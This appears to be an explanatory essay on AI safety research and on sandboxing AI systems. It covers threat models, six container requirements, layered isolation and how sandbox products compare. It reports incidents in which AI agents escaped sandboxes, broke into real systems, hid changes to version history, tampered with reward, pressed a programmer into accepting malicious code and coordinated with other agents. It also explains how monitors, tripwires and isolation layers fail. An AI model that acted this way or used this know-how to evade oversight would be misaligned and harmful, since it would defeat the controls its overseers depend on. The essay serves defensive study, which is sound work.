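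Having safety methods ready is not enough to prevent harm, however. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images as comparatively mature, but incidents have greatly increased. The main obstacles are that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted the methods, and that users can remove many of the safeguards. Research makes it possible for developers to be careful, but they may still need pressure from customers, competitors or the law to do so.

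### Differential technological development

Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of this reasoning, which he called differential technological development, in a 2002 essay on existential risks. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He thought that banning a technology indefinitely would be very hard while science in general continued, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. For instance, with nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive ones.

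Simple arithmetic shows why the order matters. Let D be the date when a dangerous AI system appears and S the date when an adequate safeguard is ready. If S is later than D, the world is exposed for

S − D.

Suppose a dangerous AI system is four years away and the safeguard against it takes five years to develop. If researchers start on the safeguard today, the world will be exposed for one year, compared with five if they wait until the system appears. Delaying the system by a year as well would close the remaining gap, so slowing AI development and starting safety research early both reduce the time the world is exposed.

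The formula also gives a test for research that has both good and bad effects. If a project brings the safeguard forward by *a* months and the dangerous system forward by *b* months, it shortens the exposure as long as *a* is greater than *b*. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* precisely, but the comparison shows that a project can speed up dangerous AI slightly and still be worthwhile.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to develop AI tools for cybersecurity that favour defenders, which is differential development within a single field. Whether a tool favours defenders may depend on whether they get it first and how quickly they can install repairs.

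### How much effort safety receives

Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. Over the whole period, it labelled 2,328 of roughly 55,000 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports an older count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, in which safety accounted for only 2% of AI research. That count covered much more of the field, so the difference between the two doesn't show how much safety research has grown.

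The number of people working on AI safety has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* adds up staff estimates for organisations in the field, and finds the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 2025 total is probably too low, since a reader pointed out that dozens of organisations were missing. It is also out of date. Organisers of AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026 alone, although many may not find jobs in the field.

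For comparison, Anthropic alone now has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Some of them do safety research, but most of the people who build and sell AI work outside Anthropic. In 2025, the safety staff at all the listed organisations combined numbered less than a quarter of Anthropic's current workforce.

Money and computing power would be better measures, because experiments on frontier models are expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but that phrase is too vague to serve as a measure. The figures for AI development are clearer. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from frontier models rose by over 400% in a year, and that investment in AI in 2026 was on course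 to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

These counts don't show whether safety research is keeping pace, because safeguards could still arrive too late even if its share of papers doubled, and a few good results could solve the most urgent problems without any increase in that share. But the counts do make it hard to argue that there are no useful ways left to spend more on safety. Casper and Mindermann call for faster public and private investment in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems in operation, and making society more resilient to failures. They made resilience a separate area in 2026 because incidents of misuse and malfunction kept growing.

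Casper and Mindermann's priorities include tests that still work when a model recognises them, safeguards that still work after users modify an open-weight model, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine AI systems. They also want companies to report serious incidents to one another. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards, and Casper and Mindermann think AI developers could do the same with little disadvantage to themselves.

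### When safety scores track capability

Some of the research in these counts may make AI no safer than it would have become anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by checking whether generally more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

They took 26 chat models and collected their results on a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks, covering such things as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the results on a common scale, they used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If B is the table of results, with a row for each model i and a column for each benchmark j, the model's capability score is

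cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ,

where the method chooses the weights wⱼ. This single number accounted for 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that they were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

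| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
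| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The first four benchmarks mostly measured general capability. A company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The last two results are more worrying because the more capable models behaved worse. The researchers also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so they recommended reporting that correlation for every new safety benchmark.

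One example is a version of BBQ, a test for social bias, in which each question contains enough information to answer it. BBQ's creators included this version to check comprehension, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety measure.

A high correlation does not make the underlying research useless. The study compared different models, whereas a safety researcher usually wants to know what a technique does to one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are and had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. The score is almost useless for showing that one model is better calibrated than another, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right, but it can still be a fair way to compare two calibration techniques on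 the same model.

The study's models are also old, and a low correlation would not be enough to make a benchmark trustworthy today. Casper and Mindermann warn that evaluation awareness undermines some tests. A model that knows it is taking a test of sycophancy could disagree with the user only because it is being tested, and its score would then be a poor measure of how it treats people the rest of the time.

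The larger objection is that safety research can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. As Ren and colleagues observe, people prefer intelligent assistants, so a model that learns to satisfy them may become more capable. In the terms used above, a and b were probably both large, and researchers still disagree about which was larger.

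The best reply is to favour projects where b is small. Ren and colleagues cite methods that have made models much more robust without necessarily improving their general abilities. Containment should also have a small b, since a better sandbox doesn't make the model inside it more capable. It could still have an indirect downside if developers felt safe enough to run more ambitious agents.

### Safety work as cover for racing

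Even research that improves safety can help a company look careful while it races to build AI. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement accusing Anthropic of this. The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, also worked on the safetywashing study. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

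*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's further, more specific complaints that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in September. He thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

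More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the containment guidelines, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, so the critics are hardly hostile to safety research. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, but not on how fast anyone else should develop AI, which the statement doesn't address.

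Anthropic generally answers its critics by saying that it wants to create a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to make AI companies compete on safety by showing that careful development could succeed commercially. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In October he had offered an example from his own company. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

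Holding back a finished model is better evidence of caution than publishing safety research, because the company loses sales. It still doesn't show whether Anthropic has slowed the race or sped it up. To answer that, we would need to know what its rivals would have done without it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), an anonymous critic of the company, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

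The charge that AI companies are racing is a poor reason to postpone safety research, since a company that raced without it would be more dangerous. The charge does justify distrusting a company that cites its safety research as proof that it can safely go faster. Amodei himself no longer thinks safety research is enough, and in September he also called for pacing AI development.

CA23 argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Judging by current performance, CA23 estimates that this lead would be less than a month. If so, almost all the safety research would have to be finished before the pause.

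## What a container has to do

Testing an AI system to find out whether it is safe to test may itself be unsafe, so Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to hold even if the system inside proved much more capable than expected.

Testers now face this problem in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have a model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before they use that sandbox for an evaluation. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out. It does this under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. Nobody has tested the second sandbox in the same way, so the problem isn't fully solved, but an unexpected failure at this stage should do less damage than one during the real evaluation.

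### How a harmless goal leads out of the box

In the Super Mario example, a system built to get a high score exploits bugs in the game and then a flaw in the software underneath. The 2016 paper explains that the system might not stop at the game because the score field can't hold a number larger than 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, and players can reach that score by running their own code.

A system might stop there, but some test software copies the score into a larger number format before passing it on, as a common set of Atari games for AI research does. A system that gets out of the game and into the software running it could then reach a much higher score. By this point it would have broken out of two restricted environments, first through clever play and then through a security breach, and its score would have shot up both times. It might go on to discover the internet and, as Babcock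 and colleagues put it, "other games of Mario suffering from low scores".

An experiment at Anthropic supports this reasoning. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then ran it through simulated security tests in which another language model generated the result of every action. Anthropic reports that the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the sandbox was simulated, the experiment measures the model's willingness to escape rather than its ability to do so.

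Testing can give a system further motives to control the test environment and find security flaws. Babcock and colleagues expected that a system that knew it was being tested would try to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested for. Either action would help it pass.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes the opponent that a security system must withstand. For a contained AI, it covers what the AI may aim for, what it can do, what it knows about its surroundings and which people it can reach.

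In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues expect an advanced AI to acquire resources and protect itself, as people who want to stop AI development fear, and also to improve and copy itself. They point out that this theory is useful even if it is false, because it sets an upper limit on how difficult containment could be. Engineers can use it to design for a hostile system without believing that theirs is hostile.

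The system's own aims are only one source of danger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, lists three: users who misuse an agent, a model that misbehaves, and outside attackers. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards inside the model had little to detect, since Claude was doing what its user had asked. The trick would have failed if Claude had had no access to the login details, and the same restriction would have protected them from a malicious user, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker.

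To describe abilities, the 2017 guidelines use a list of broad skills from Nick Bostrom. A system that is good at planning and hacking might escape through flaws in software. One that is good at technology research might also find physical ways to send signals that its developers had overlooked. A socially skilled system might persuade somebody to let it out, and other skills could give it something to offer or threaten. Developers have to assess these skills separately, because a system can be superhuman at one task and useless at another. (The chess computer Deep Blue could beat the world champion but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.)

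Any such assessment soon goes out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. In August 2025, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* described accidental damage as the main current concern and treated misaligned models that attack their sandboxes as a future one. Less than a year later, an agent in an AISI test invented several identities and used them to press a real programmer to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

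An AI system could use information about its container, its developers or people in general to escape. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues suggested withholding books on psychology, negotiation and computer security. This is hardly practical for today's language models, which learn from huge collections of text on every subject, but developers can still keep the details of a particular container out of the training data. Babcock and colleagues also noted a conflict with value learning, because a system needs information about people to learn what they value but could use the same information to manipulate them.

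False beliefs can be just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it online. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly believing they were part of the exercise. As in the Mario example, the system treated whatever it could reach as part of the task. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, which may be wrong.

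The last part of the threat model is people. Only a few need to work directly with a contained system, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they would be under great stress, and a clever system might trick them. An employee might also release the system for ideological reasons, or a spy might damage the container while trying to steal the model. Babcock and colleagues also worried about messages to people who don't understand why a simple action, such as plugging something in, could be dangerous.

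AISI's agent contacted strangers who had not agreed to take part in a test. One of them refused the malicious code, but AISI admits that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A threat model for an agent with internet access therefore has to include everyone the agent could contact. It should also include other AI agents, since one agent may persuade or exploit another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about agents in everyday use and concludes that designers have to consider the whole network around an agent.

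### The six requirements of 2016

The 2016 paper derives its requirements from an ideal in which developers can treat everything the system does as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function's output depends only on its inputs, and running it changes nothing else. In symbols, each step would be

(output, new memory) = f(input, old memory, random seed).

The seed is a recorded number from which the computer generates all its random choices. Real computers depart from this ideal in many ways, and each requirement rules out some of these departures.

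The container must block unintended channels, so that information enters and leaves only through the ones developers know about. Blocking internet access is the obvious step, but a system might also read deleted files that are still on the disk, or communicate through the radio interference that its computer gives off.

Logs must be trustworthy. If a programmer pauses the system to inspect it, the screen should show the computation actually taking place, not a display controlled by the system. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains teams of agents in a shared sandbox, therefore records every tool call outside the sandbox.

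A container's checks must be reliable, including tripwires, which halt a system when they detect a sign of danger. The system should not be able to remove tripwires or study them in detail. In *Avalon-M1*, an agent could replace the programs that a check inside the sandbox would use, so a server outside the sandbox compares the files with a list from the start of the session. Taking a digital fingerprint of the programs inside the sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent could also replace the tools that produce the fingerprint.

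A check is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Reproducibility means developers can rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same behaviour, so they can study a fault closely. This is difficult for an agent that has used the live internet, because websites change. Anthropic is using an approximate method to investigate its own incidents. It reruns the models with specific changes to their environment, which may show what led them to act as they did.

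Secure reset means restoring the hardware to its original condition after a test. Wiping the disk is not enough if the system has altered the firmware, which is the basic software stored inside components such as network cards. A dormant copy of the system could survive there until the next test, so the system should never have the access needed to rewrite firmware.

Sixth, a container must isolate tests from one another, so that experiments running at the same time or on the same machine cannot exchange information. During AISI's test, an agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI intends most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, but a shared message board still emerged among them in 2026.

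### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, mainly helps with the first requirement. Radio signals can still cross it, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create a connection to get around a technical problem. An air gap would have prevented AISI's agents from meeting on GitHub, but it would not prevent one agent from leaving a message for another on the same machine.

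Disconnecting a system from the network does not help meet the other four requirements. The system could still rewrite its logs, disable its tripwires or alter its firmware, and its behaviour would be no easier to reproduce.

Singh and colleagues have a rule that explains why strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. They limit any claim about a system to the strength of its weakest necessary evidence:

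strength of claim ≤ min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is the strength of one kind of evidence that the claim needs. Suppose the claim is that a system behaved safely throughout a test. Excellent isolation adds nothing to this claim if the logs are unreliable, because the developers don't know how the system behaved.

### What developers are willing to pay for

The six requirements describe a finished container. The 2017 guidelines list seven problems that its builders have to solve:

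- writing the threat model;
- balancing security against usability;
- choosing the concrete mechanisms that confine the system;
- managing sensitive information;
- dealing with human factors, such as manipulation and mistakes;
- designing tripwires;
- ensuring graceful degradation, so that the failure of one part does not open the whole container.

Solving one of these problems can make another harder. A tripwire's report might quote text that the system wrote to manipulate its readers, so the report may have to leave out details. The system's developers would then know less about what had gone wrong.

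*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of this work, objected that the language for describing containment was not yet precise enough for practical use. This was reasonable, since the guidelines left most of the seven problems to future research. AISI's later toolkit is more concrete, with separate isolation ratings for the tools an agent may use, the computer it runs on and the network it can reach.

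To help developers balance security against usability, Babcock and colleagues divided containment into three levels according to its cost:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples | When they thought it suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, ordinary sandboxes | Research that still needs breakthroughs to reach human-level AI |
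| Medium | Noticeable, but not many times the normal cost | Specialised hardware; outside supervision that staff test with drills | Systems that may be close to human level |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers; running the AI entirely on encrypted data | Superintelligent systems |

In 2016 they thought that the research of the time needed no more than light containment, and that nothing heavier was likely to be adopted. They doubted light containment would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself, but they also expected a developer who used heavy containment in a competitive field to fall behind. A method's level can change as tools improve. For example, a fast and secure method that doesn't work with researchers' usual software counts as medium until somebody makes it compatible.

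Anthropic's three main agent products rely largely on sandboxes and virtual machines, which would count as light containment under the guidelines. Anthropic has found that this kind of containment can make a product more convenient. Its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before most actions. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely, and requests fell by 84%.

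Stronger isolation caused more problems. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product became unusable, so Anthropic moved the software that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from customers' security software. This is a general problem with containment, because isolating an agent can also prevent its supervisors from seeing what it does.

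Developers accept more disruption to their work after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Few companies would have chosen such a delay when the danger was hypothetical.

### When the system may be an opponent

In April 2026, the public learned that a frontier language model had escaped its sandbox, taken unauthorised actions and hidden changes it had made to a project's version history. Mitchell (2026) responded in *When the Agent Is the Adversary* with five requirements for containing an agent that may be working against its container.

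Mitchell places the escape among 698 incidents of AI scheming that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented between October 2025 and March 2026. Such incidents became 4.9 times as frequent over that period. A blog post with the same main title, *When the Agent Is the Adversary* (2026), adds that online discussion of scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater public attention probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

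| Mitchell's requirement | What it demands | Closest 2016 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust separation | Separate layers limit the agent's privileges and check that its actions fit its instructions | No unintended channels |
| Sequential intent inference | Monitors judge whole series of actions, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan | Reliable checks |
| Independent integrity monitoring | Software beyond the agent's reach checks that the container is intact | Reliable checks |
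| Adversarial audit isolation | The agent cannot tell what its developers are recording | Trustworthy logs |
| Capability envelope enforcement | Monitors react when behaviour departs from the expected pattern | None |

The main addition is attention to purpose. The 2016 requirements mainly cover whether information crosses the boundary and whether the records are accurate. An agent with permission to send email or publish code could satisfy all of them and still do harm through a permitted channel. Mitchell's monitors would be designed to infer the purpose of a series of permitted actions. This is much harder than blocking a connection, and the monitors will sometimes be wrong.

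The fifth requirement would work by comparing an agent's actions with its usual behavior. For instance, if an agent usually contacts outside computers in 1% of its steps, a sudden rise to 20% would raise an alarm even if no rule forbade any single connection. This comparison would also raise a false alarm when a user gave the agent an unusual but legitimate task.

Mitchell's list omits reproducibility, secure reset and isolation between tests, perhaps because it focuses less on laboratory experiments. The messages between AISI's agents suggest that at least isolation belongs on the list. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from the year's incidents, recommends a monitor for information shared between separate runs.

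Hiding the audit from the agent is also difficult. The blog post notes that an agent must be able to read its safety rules to follow them, and could look for ways around them. Developers can state the rules openly and hide how they check compliance, but a model may have learned about common monitoring methods from published research.

According to Mitchell, no publicly described system meets all five requirements. The blog post gives Mitchell's ratings of three systems, which each partly meet two requirements. Mitchell has published patents that address several of the requirements, and so has an interest in the conclusion that developers need them.

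Mitchell goes further and calls this kind of containment the only durable safety strategy, because equally capable models, including ones with open weights, will inevitably spread. That argument seems weak, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a container.

Treating the agent as an opponent is useful because it makes engineers decide exactly which parts of the container they trust. *Kairos* (2026), a design for supervising agents, requires everything the agent does to the outside world to pass through a monitor. The monitor must be tamper-proof, examine every action, and be small enough for people to check that it works. The design treats the agent and all its tools as fully hostile, but it assumes that the monitor covers every channel, which takes the first requirement of 2016 for granted.

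*Airlock* (2026) assumes a worse case, in which the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel, the core of the operating system around it. The agent still must not be able to stop or alter the logs, so a separate protected system keeps them. The designers have to trust that system and the hardware beneath it.

Rare failures also matter more. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to its incidents, or about one in 23,500. A developer who had watched 100 of those runs would have had roughly a 0.4% chance of seeing one of the six. Developers may be able to tolerate an accidental fault that rare, but an opponent that finds a hole can use it repeatedly and, like AISI's agent, leave directions for others.

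Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own in these incidents, and considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The container still failed, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

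## Building the layers of isolation

In 2016, no existing software met all six requirements for a container. Babcock and colleagues proposed building one by nesting several ordinary security mechanisms, each of which blocks only some of the ways out.

### Inside one computer

The innermost barrier is the programming language. If a program contains no instruction for opening a network connection, it should be unable to open one, however capable it is. But programs written in languages such as C++ often contain memory errors that let unexpected data change what the program does. An AI system with such an error in its code might trigger it by computing with a particular number. Languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent most of these errors, but many machine-learning libraries use C++ components for speed, and replacing them all would be expensive. Even then the defence would be incomplete,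 because researchers have corrupted memory from inside a JavaScript program by provoking a hardware fault.

The next barrier is the operating system. A program uses system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel. An operating-system sandbox blocks the calls that the program doesn't need. This adds very little delay, which matters because an agent may run a piece of code for only a twentieth of a second. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox of this kind, is designed to start in under a hundredth of a second.

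Docker containers combine several of these operating-system features. Their main weakness is that all the containers on a machine share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a flaw in the kernel therefore affects every one of them. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over two years, compared with 11 in the five sandboxing programs they studied. An agent inside a sandbox could reach only some of the kernel flaws, but a single one might be enough for it to escape.

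One remedy is a substitute kernel such as gVisor, which answers most system calls itself, so an attack written for the Linux kernel reaches gVisor instead. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made reading files 20–40% slower. This had little effect on the agents because they waited between half a second and three seconds for each response from the model. Software that depends on unusual system calls may run badly under gVisor or not at all.

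A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system and kernel. MicroVMs are stripped-down versions that start quickly enough for each job to have its own. An agent that took over the kernel inside a microVM would still have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the imitation, to reach the real computer. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon and other cloud companies use microVMs to run code they don't trust.

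Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on the same server. They checked whether a program inside could read 28 details of the real computer, such as its processor model, and looked up the published flaws in the engine underneath each product:

| Product and type | Details exposed, out of 28 | Flaws in two years | Flaws that might allow an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (Docker container) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
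| gVisor (substitute kernel) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Arrakis (microVM) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E2B (microVM) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Microsandbox (microVM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for Microsandbox are weak evidence that it is secure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published academic study of its engine and no automated testing by its developers, so they left it out of their ranking on flaws. The three microVM flaws in the fourth column became public in 2026, but nobody had published a complete attack using any of them. Engine developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but fixes could be slow to reach the products. Arrakis had gone over 15 months without an engine update, and the version of E2B that customers run themselves had gone 13.

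An emulator isolates a program by reading its instructions one at a time and imitating their effects, so the program never runs directly on the processor. Malware analysts use emulators because they can watch every step the program takes. Emulation is very slow, which is why Babcock and colleagues counted it as medium containment. Emulators can also have flaws, as the one running the game did in the Super Mario example.

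### Cutting the connections

Network separation controls which other computers an agent can reach. A firewall or proxy compares each connection with a list of permitted addresses. *Isolation Levels* describes how this works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's sandboxes start without internet access. In the strict setting, a tester can allow access to the whole internet or to individual sites, and the tester's list replaces whatever the task requests. Checking the list takes little computing power, but a test can fail if the list omits a site it needs.

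The rules apply only to traffic that leaves the sandbox. Some AI companies let their models search the web or run code on the company's own servers, which a tester's firewall doesn't control. METR therefore advises testers to treat these features as network access and to turn them off for most high-risk tests.

An air gap removes the outside connection. It has to enclose the computers that run the model as well as the sandbox, because the agent needs both. A tester who normally uses a model through the internet would need a copy on site, and staff would have to carry software and results across the gap by hand. Shielding can block the radio signals that still cross an air gap, but it is mainly a military technology and few laboratories have it.

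### Graphics processors, clusters and package stores

These mechanisms work best for an ordinary program on a single computer. Large AI models usually run across many machines on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

GPUs share memory with the computer around them but lack some of the protections that ordinary processors have. The software that operates them is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can be very serious. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues suggested checking and limiting the commands that a program may send to a GPU, but they were not sure how best to reduce the risk. GPU access remains a problem, and METR reports that none of its hardened sandboxes can provide it. METR can run the part of a task that needs a GPU in an ordinary container, and it recommends compensating for the weaker isolation with closer monitoring,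 human approval of actions, no internet access or separate machines.

A cluster is difficult to contain because the connections between its machines must stay open to carry large amounts of data. Babcock and colleagues imagined a cluster without internet access in which every machine ran an untrusted AI process alongside a more privileged program that enforced the rules. None of the sandboxing tools they examined had been designed for this, and they expected most to need a lot of careful adaptation.

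Testers usually avoid both problems by leaving the model outside the sandbox and confining only its actions. This is reasonable as long as the model can affect the world only through commands that other software carries out for it. The sandbox would not help if the model could exploit a flaw in the software that runs it.

A shared service creates a different problem, because developers open the boundary on purpose. Programming agents often need to install packages of ready-made software. OpenAI gave some of its sandboxes access to an internal package store so that they could do this without general internet access. But such a store may need to fetch packages from the internet, which would connect the sandboxes to it indirectly. In the OpenAI incident, agents got out through an unknown flaw in the package service. The technology news site The Stack reports that, according to OpenAI's disclosures,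 the design of the sandboxes was not at fault. A developer can avoid the connection by installing everything before the run, but only if they can predict what the agent will need.

### Layers that fail together

Any of these barriers may have an undiscovered flaw, so builders use defence in depth, which means arranging several different barriers so that one failure does not open the whole container. Babcock and colleagues proposed nesting the layers so that an agent could attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it. They wanted to put alarms in the outer layers, which are harder for an agent to reach, so that developers could stop a run when the first layer broke.

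How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that a container has three layers and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that the layers also share a weakness, perhaps a flaw in a kernel on which they all depend, and that it opens all three once in 1,000 runs. The chance of an escape becomes

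0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001,

so the container is about a thousand times worse. If p is the chance of an escape in one run, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over 10,000 runs, this is about 1% for the independent layers and 99.995% for the layers with the shared weakness.

A fourth layer that also failed once in 100 runs would make the first container a hundred times safer. It would hardly improve the second if it had the same shared weakness, so the builder should look for that weakness before adding more layers. Ten thousand runs is not many, given that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 when it investigated its incidents. Over that many runs, even the container with independent layers would have a 13% chance of at least one escape. The calculation is optimistic in treating failures as random, because an agent that has learned how to defeat a layer may be able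 to do so every time.

Two Docker containers, one inside the other, are not independent layers because they depend on the same kernel. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended combining mechanisms of different kinds. AISI does this in SandboxEscapeBench, its test of whether agents can break out of Docker containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out is still in the virtual machine, not on AISI's real computer.

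Some products make it hard to add layers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked at seven standard Linux protections, one of which they could not test on their server. Daytona's settings blocked five of the other six, and a customer would have to change the product's source code to add them. The three microVM products blocked none, though the researchers mostly inferred this from the code and did not check that everything would still run with the protections on.

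People can also be a shared weakness, for instance if one employee configures every layer and misunderstands what the agent should be able to reach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws the lesson that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must also be independent of one another. Otherwise, a single flaw could both open the sandbox and switch off the alarm.

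### What testers use now

The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which AISI released in August 2025, makes several of these mechanisms available to other testers. It extends Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so neither Inspect nor the model has to run inside it.

AISI offers three versions for different levels of risk. The simplest uses Docker containers. Another uses Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, to build more complicated environments and start or stop containers as needed. The third, for high-risk tests, uses Proxmox to provide full virtual machines. A written protocol helps testers choose among the three versions.

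AISI uses all of these and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation to adopt the toolkit. Apollo, which also tests AI models, dropped its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months, partly because of Inspect's secure sandboxes. This is good evidence that the toolkit is practical, but weaker evidence that it would contain an agent determined to escape. Inspect has to receive the results of each command from the sandbox, and AISI warned in 2025 that a future agent might use those results to attack Inspect.

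METR's system also keeps a trusted program outside the sandbox to make all the calls to the model, so METR can keep the model's login details away from the agent. In the strict setting, the system won't start a test if it cannot apply any one of the required controls, so a tester won't believe that a protection is on when it isn't. But the strict setting is the default only if the person running the system chooses it, and the standard setting usually provides only an ordinary container.

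### The model as an untrusted user

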